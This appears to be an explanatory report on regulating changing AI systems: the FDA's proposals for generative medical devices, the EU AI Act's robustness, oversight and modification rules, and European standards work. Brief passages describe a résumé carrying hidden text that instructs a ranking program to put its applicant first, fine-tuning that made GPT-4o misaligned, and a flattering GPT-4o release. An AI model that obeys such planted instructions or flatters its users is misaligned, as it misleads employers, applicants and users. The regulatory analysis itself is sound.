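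Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes the proposals, which are neither draft nor final guidance. The proposals would classify a device's risk by how much the device does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The examples in the following table are invented.

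| | Limited consequences | Severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Provides information | Explains how to use a skin cream | Estimates a patient's risk of a stroke |
| Acts on its own | Reschedules a routine check-up | Changes an insulin dose |

A device's risk category is not always obvious. A program that rates how urgently patients need care can cause harm by sending a heart attack patient home, but also by sending so many healthy people to the emergency department that others have to wait. The paper also raises the question of whether advice to patients is riskier than the same advice to doctors, who are more likely to recognize a mistake.

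### Testing a device like a doctor

Since nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering an assessment modeled on how clinicians train and qualify. The company would first broadly test the device's medical knowledge, safe behavior, communication and ability to handle new cases. It would then have to confirm that the device works under realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean running it on old patient records or alongside normal care without using its answers, or conducting a randomized trial.

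An examiner can judge from a few hundred questions how a medical student would answer thousands of others, because people who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones. This isn't always true of AI systems, which weakens the comparison with doctors. KataGo would have passed any playing test designed for Go professionals, yet it lost to a trick that amateurs can handle. The second stage reduces this risk, but a trial might still be too small to include the unusual conversations in which the device fails.

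Unlike a qualified doctor, a generative device can also change overnight. The paper suggests repeating the original tests at intervals against the original pass marks. A change plan could then allow some updates without a new application. As with other devices, this would prevent performance from falling below the starting level but would not by itself protect later improvements.

### More uncertainty before release

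The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. If a company tests 300 conversations and finds no dangerous answer, then by the rule for failure-free miles it can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of conversations contain one. With 3,000 conversations, the limit would be 0.1%. If the device has 10,000 conversations a day, almost 100 of them could still contain a dangerous answer after the smaller test, and almost 10 after the larger one.

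In one form of monitoring in the paper, clinicians review a random sample of real conversations. If they review 100 of the 10,000 conversations each day, they see on average 1 of every 100 dangerous answers. About 100 patients will have received a dangerous answer by the time the reviewers find the first. This number is the same whether such answers are common or rare, although reviewers take longer to find rare ones. To reduce it, the company has to review more conversations or select the riskiest ones instead of sampling at random.

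This may be acceptable for a device that explains how to use a skin cream, because patients get a useful product sooner, but it would be hard to justify for one that changes insulin doses. The two axes could help the FDA make this distinction, but only if the agency also decides how much monitoring each level of risk requires and what happens when a company fails to do that monitoring.

The FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with competing views on how best to regulate these devices.

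### When someone else changes the model

Many generative devices use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company develops and sells access to. That company can change the model without asking the device manufacturer. A change plan covers the changes the manufacturer intends to make, so it may not cover an update that the manufacturer didn't plan and doesn't control. Mondaq reports that the discussion paper asks how manufacturers could detect and control such updates.

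A manufacturer could sign a contract that gives it a fixed version of the model and notice before that version is withdrawn. It could also run the same few hundred test conversations every day and look for a change in the answers. The daily test would catch a large change quickly, but it could miss a change that affects only questions outside the test.

The FDA also suggests letting a foundation model's developer voluntarily file confidential information about the model with the agency. Device manufacturers could refer to this file in their own applications without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the file would help with later updates only if the developer kept it current.

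## The EU AI Act on robustness, continued learning and modified systems

The European Union's AI Act applies one set of rules to AI in many fields, from hiring to border control, whereas the FDA regulates AI as part of its work on medical devices. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer is the organization that uses it. The most demanding requirements apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

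### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first consists of AI systems that are products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of those products. The product must also need an outside assessment. The second group consists of sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. A provider can decide that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work, but must document its reasons.

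*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which have not begun yet.

| Group | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the duties will begin on the new dates even if the standards are still unfinished.

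Most of the Act does not apply directly to road vehicles. A robotaxi like Waymo's would come under EU vehicle law, which will adopt corresponding requirements later. The Omnibus treated machinery similarly. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude components that only make a product more convenient or efficient, unless their failure would endanger people or property.

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a company releases a hiring program in November 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the company later makes a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason not to update an old system, even when an update would make it safer. The Omnibus does not define a significant design change, so it is unclear whether ordinary retraining counts.

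### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The Act's main rules on internal safety are in Article 15. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. A provider can achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The system must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit its weaknesses to change how it behaves.

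The article contains no numbers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and expect them to be difficult to apply to machine learning. One difficulty is that a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of robustness. In the recycling example, the maker of the first camera program could truthfully declare its low average error, but a customer would not learn from it how a sticker affects the program.

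The line between ordinary use and attack can also be unclear. Suppose a job applicant's résumé contains white text, invisible to a recruiter, that tells the ranking program to put the applicant first. The applicant had permission to submit the résumé but not to manipulate the ranking. A sensible provider would protect against this whether it falls under robustness or cybersecurity.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. A hiring program can easily create such a loop, because an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them. If the program wrongly rejects good applicants, it never receives the evidence that would correct it.

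For example, suppose equal numbers of equally good men and women apply, but the first version gives women only 45% of the places on the shortlist. Each new version learns from the people hired through the previous one, carries over their proportions and adds the same original error. After *k* versions, the ratio of women to men on the shortlist is

(45/55)^*k*.

Women's share falls to 40% with the second version and 27% with the fifth, although the applicants have not changed. The provider could limit the effect by having employers interview some randomly chosen applicants and training the program on those results too. The rule concerns both internal and external safety, because the loop is a fault in how the system learns and it harms applicants.

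### Risk management and human oversight

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (such as privacy and freedom from discrimination) for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance.

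The duty to identify foreseeable risks does not at first cover unknown situations. Article 9 therefore requires the provider to look for new risks in the data it gathers after release. ISO 21448 similarly requires a carmaker to act on a hazardous scenario once it becomes known.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, overrule its output and stop it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But being able to intervene does not ensure that anyone will. The Uber operator in Tempe, for example, could have taken over at any time. A recruiter who has to check 400 rejections in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and may approve nearly all of them.

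### Monitoring and incident reports

Under Article 72, the provider must systematically collect and analyze data on how its system performs after release. The Act originally required the Commission to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The European Parliament and Council replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties for hiring systems begin.

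Monitoring for discrimination takes a lot of data, since no single rejection proves it. Suppose a program shortlists 20% of equally qualified applicants from one group and 18% from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the provider needs about 6,000 applicants from each group. A single employer may never have that many, but a provider could combine data from all its customers. The provider may also need to know applicants' ethnicity or health status. The amended Act allows it to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, when other data would not be enough.

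Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model generally reports not to a national authority but to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for such systems.

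A near miss is not normally a serious incident. If a sepsis alarm misses a patient but a nurse notices the illness in time, the provider may have nothing to report under Article 73. The provider should still use the case in its monitoring, because staff may not notice the next missed case in time.

Most of these articles concern both kinds of safety.

| Article | Internal question | External question |
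|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | What could go wrong in the system? | Whom could it harm, and is the remaining risk acceptable? |
| 14, human oversight | Can a person notice a fault? | Can that person prevent the harm? |
| 15, robustness | Does the system withstand faults and attacks? | Could its learning increase bias against people? |
| 72, monitoring | Has performance changed? | Does the system still meet the requirements that protect people? |
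| 73, incident reports | What caused the incident? | Has someone suffered serious harm or a breach of their rights? |

### When an update creates a new system

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Later changes to the system may require a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, explains the rules. The paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in being able to update their systems easily.

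Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then legally counts as a new system and needs a new assessment, but the provider does not have to repeat tests of parts that the change did not affect.

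Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system from a new conformity assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. This resembles the FDA's change plan, but for most Annex III systems, including hiring programs, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no authority has to approve the planned changes first.

### One hiring program in three versions

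Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and a supermarket chain uses it. The original assessment allows the company to retrain the program every six months on the past year's applications. Each new version must shortlist at least 80% of the suitable applicants in a fixed test set, and its shortlisting rates for suitable men and suitable women must not differ by more than three percentage points.

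The first retrained version finds 83% of suitable applicants, with a difference of two percentage points between men and women. The company followed its plan and the version passed the tests, so the change is not a substantial modification. The company keeps a record of the tests and releases the update without a new conformity assessment.

For the next version, the company adds video interviews to the training data. The program now finds 88% of suitable applicants, but the difference between men and women rises to six points. The plan did not include video, and the change affects compliance, so this is a substantial modification. The company has to reduce or justify the difference and complete a new assessment before release.

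The supermarket then uses the original program to choose employees for promotion. Nobody has changed the software, but it has a new purpose and has never been tested on existing employees. CERRE considers a move from one use listed in Annex III to another a substantial change. The supermarket therefore becomes the provider of the modified system and must carry out the assessment.

| Version | Substantial modification? | Who must reassess it |
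|---|---|---|
| Retrained within the plan | No | Nobody, but the software company runs the planned tests |
| Retrained with video interviews | Yes | The software company |
| Used for promotions | Yes | The supermarket |

The supermarket would also have become the provider if it had added the video data itself. A supermarket may know little about testing AI, so the Act requires the software company to help. The European Parliament and Council specified in 2026 that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also added fines for companies that don't cooperate.

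### Changes that are harder to classify

CERRE describes several less obvious cases. An employer might use a program for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level jobs, or lower the minimum score for the shortlist through a setting the provider built in. A provider might replace the language model inside its program with a newer one. Changing the minimum score affects who gets an interview without changing the model's weights, just as a hospital's choice of threshold affects which patients trigger a sepsis alert. A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by assessing a range of settings in advance and blocking settings outside that range.

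Providers also have a reason to plan for as many changes as possible, because each planned change avoids a new assessment. A plan that allowed retraining on "any relevant data" would make the exemption almost unlimited. On CERRE's reading, changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, so a provider that wants to allow more changes has to examine more risks at the start. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments.

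A planned update can also make another system unsafe. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a program to rate patients' risk before surgery. A separate alarm uses these ratings to set how closely it monitors patients afterwards. The rating program's provider makes a planned recalibration that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. Suppose the program now rates 20% of patients as high-risk instead of 30%. At least one patient in ten then gets a less sensitive alarm, although nobody has changed the alarm or tested it with the new ratings. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, but the combination may be less safe. Leveson's method of hazard analysis is better suited to finding this danger than two separate assessments.

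The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can run such tests under Article 60. CERRE finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models and other systems, so it is unclear how the Act treats a trial like the one OpenAI ran on real users before releasing its flattering version of GPT-4o.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

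A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single intended purpose to assess, so the Act has separate rules for these models. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Legal 500 notes that duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and that the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

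Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The code also requires developers to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

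Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original has systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for systemic risk. If the company cannot find out how much computing the original took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 calculations.

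Very few companies will reach this limit. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about

6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 calculations.

If the original training took 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, the limit is 10^25, more than a million times as much. Yet in experiments, fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code made it give misaligned answers about unrelated subjects. The amount of computing is easy to measure but is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behavior.

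The limit spares thousands of small companies from duties meant for the largest developers. A company that fine-tunes a model for a high-risk use, such as hiring, must still meet the requirements for high-risk systems, no matter how little computing it uses. The main gap is modified models without a high-risk purpose, such as a companion chatbot that now answers some requests it used to refuse.

Purpose is also hard to determine when the system is a general assistant. CERRE asks whether an employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if staff use such an assistant to compare job applicants. A low threshold would make many ordinary businesses providers, while a high one would let them avoid the rules by using a general assistant instead of a dedicated hiring program. An AI agent could also start ranking applicants during a broader task without anyone choosing that purpose. CERRE considers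 the current rules poorly suited to that case.

### The state of the European standards

The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission has asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in areas including risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers don't have to follow these standards. But once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise.

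Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, shows that most of the main standards were still drafts in July 2026. The standards committee had published EN 18286, on quality management. In May it had sent out drafts for comment, including *AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging.

The status of the robustness standard is less clear. The Serbian standards institute's page *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025) describes a draft on accuracy and robustness that was open for comment until January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité listed a draft on transparency under the same number, and its list of major projects included no general standard on robustness. The list covers only 17 of the committee's 35 projects, so the work may continue under another number.

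The earlier draft's scope refers to high-level requirements for all sectors, to be adapted to particular uses. Such a standard can require a provider to test its system under changed conditions, but it is unlikely to specify how many errors a hiring program or a medical device may make. The international series ISO/IEC 24029 has the same limitation.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, may matter most for systems that change. It is intended to cover Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications. Good procedures would help an inspector find out who approved an update and which tests it passed, but they would not by themselves limit how much worse an update may be than the version it replaces.

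### Whether a standard can decide what is acceptable

Critics argue that standards committees should not make decisions about rights. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the Act's real rule-making.

Lack of expertise is not the only difficulty, because choosing between technical measures can also mean choosing between ideas of fairness. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women are suitable. A program shortlists 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones, whatever their sex.

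| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 240 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 70 | 80 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 31% | 24% |

The program treats equally suitable people alike, but shortlists a larger share of men than of women. To equalize the shares, it would have to treat equally suitable men and women differently. The employer's idea of suitability may also reflect past discrimination. An engineer can calculate each measure, but cannot determine mathematically which one the law should require. If a standard required one of them, its writers would be deciding a question that courts and legislators have a better claim to decide.

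There is also a dispute about who takes part. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant preparing a report on the process asked the Commission in January 2025 about the standards organizations' transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee.

In defending a decision to speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) say that the comment stage ensures "full transparency and inclusiveness" because it is open to all national members and stakeholders. If a draft receives enough support at this stage, they skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version, which they call an exceptional and temporary measure. But a group that objects to a draft's definition of fairness could then see companies using it before the committee has dealt with the objection. Their defence also doesn't address whether a standard should settle questions of rights at all.

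A stronger defense is that somebody has to turn words like "appropriate" and "acceptable" into tests. Without a standard, each provider decides what they mean, with less outside scrutiny than a committee receives. The committee is also working on a standard for managing bias and a technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights. Despite the presumption of conformity, a job applicant can still sue an employer for discrimination even if the hiring program followed every standard.

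Standards could therefore specify how to measure differences between groups and require providers to report them, while legislators and courts decide which differences are lawful. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* addresses the second task by proposing legal tests for whether a provider has done enough to reduce a risk, and it counts effects on fundamental rights as part of that risk. These tests would still require judgment in each case, which gives providers less certainty than a fixed number but lets a court consider who was harmed and why.
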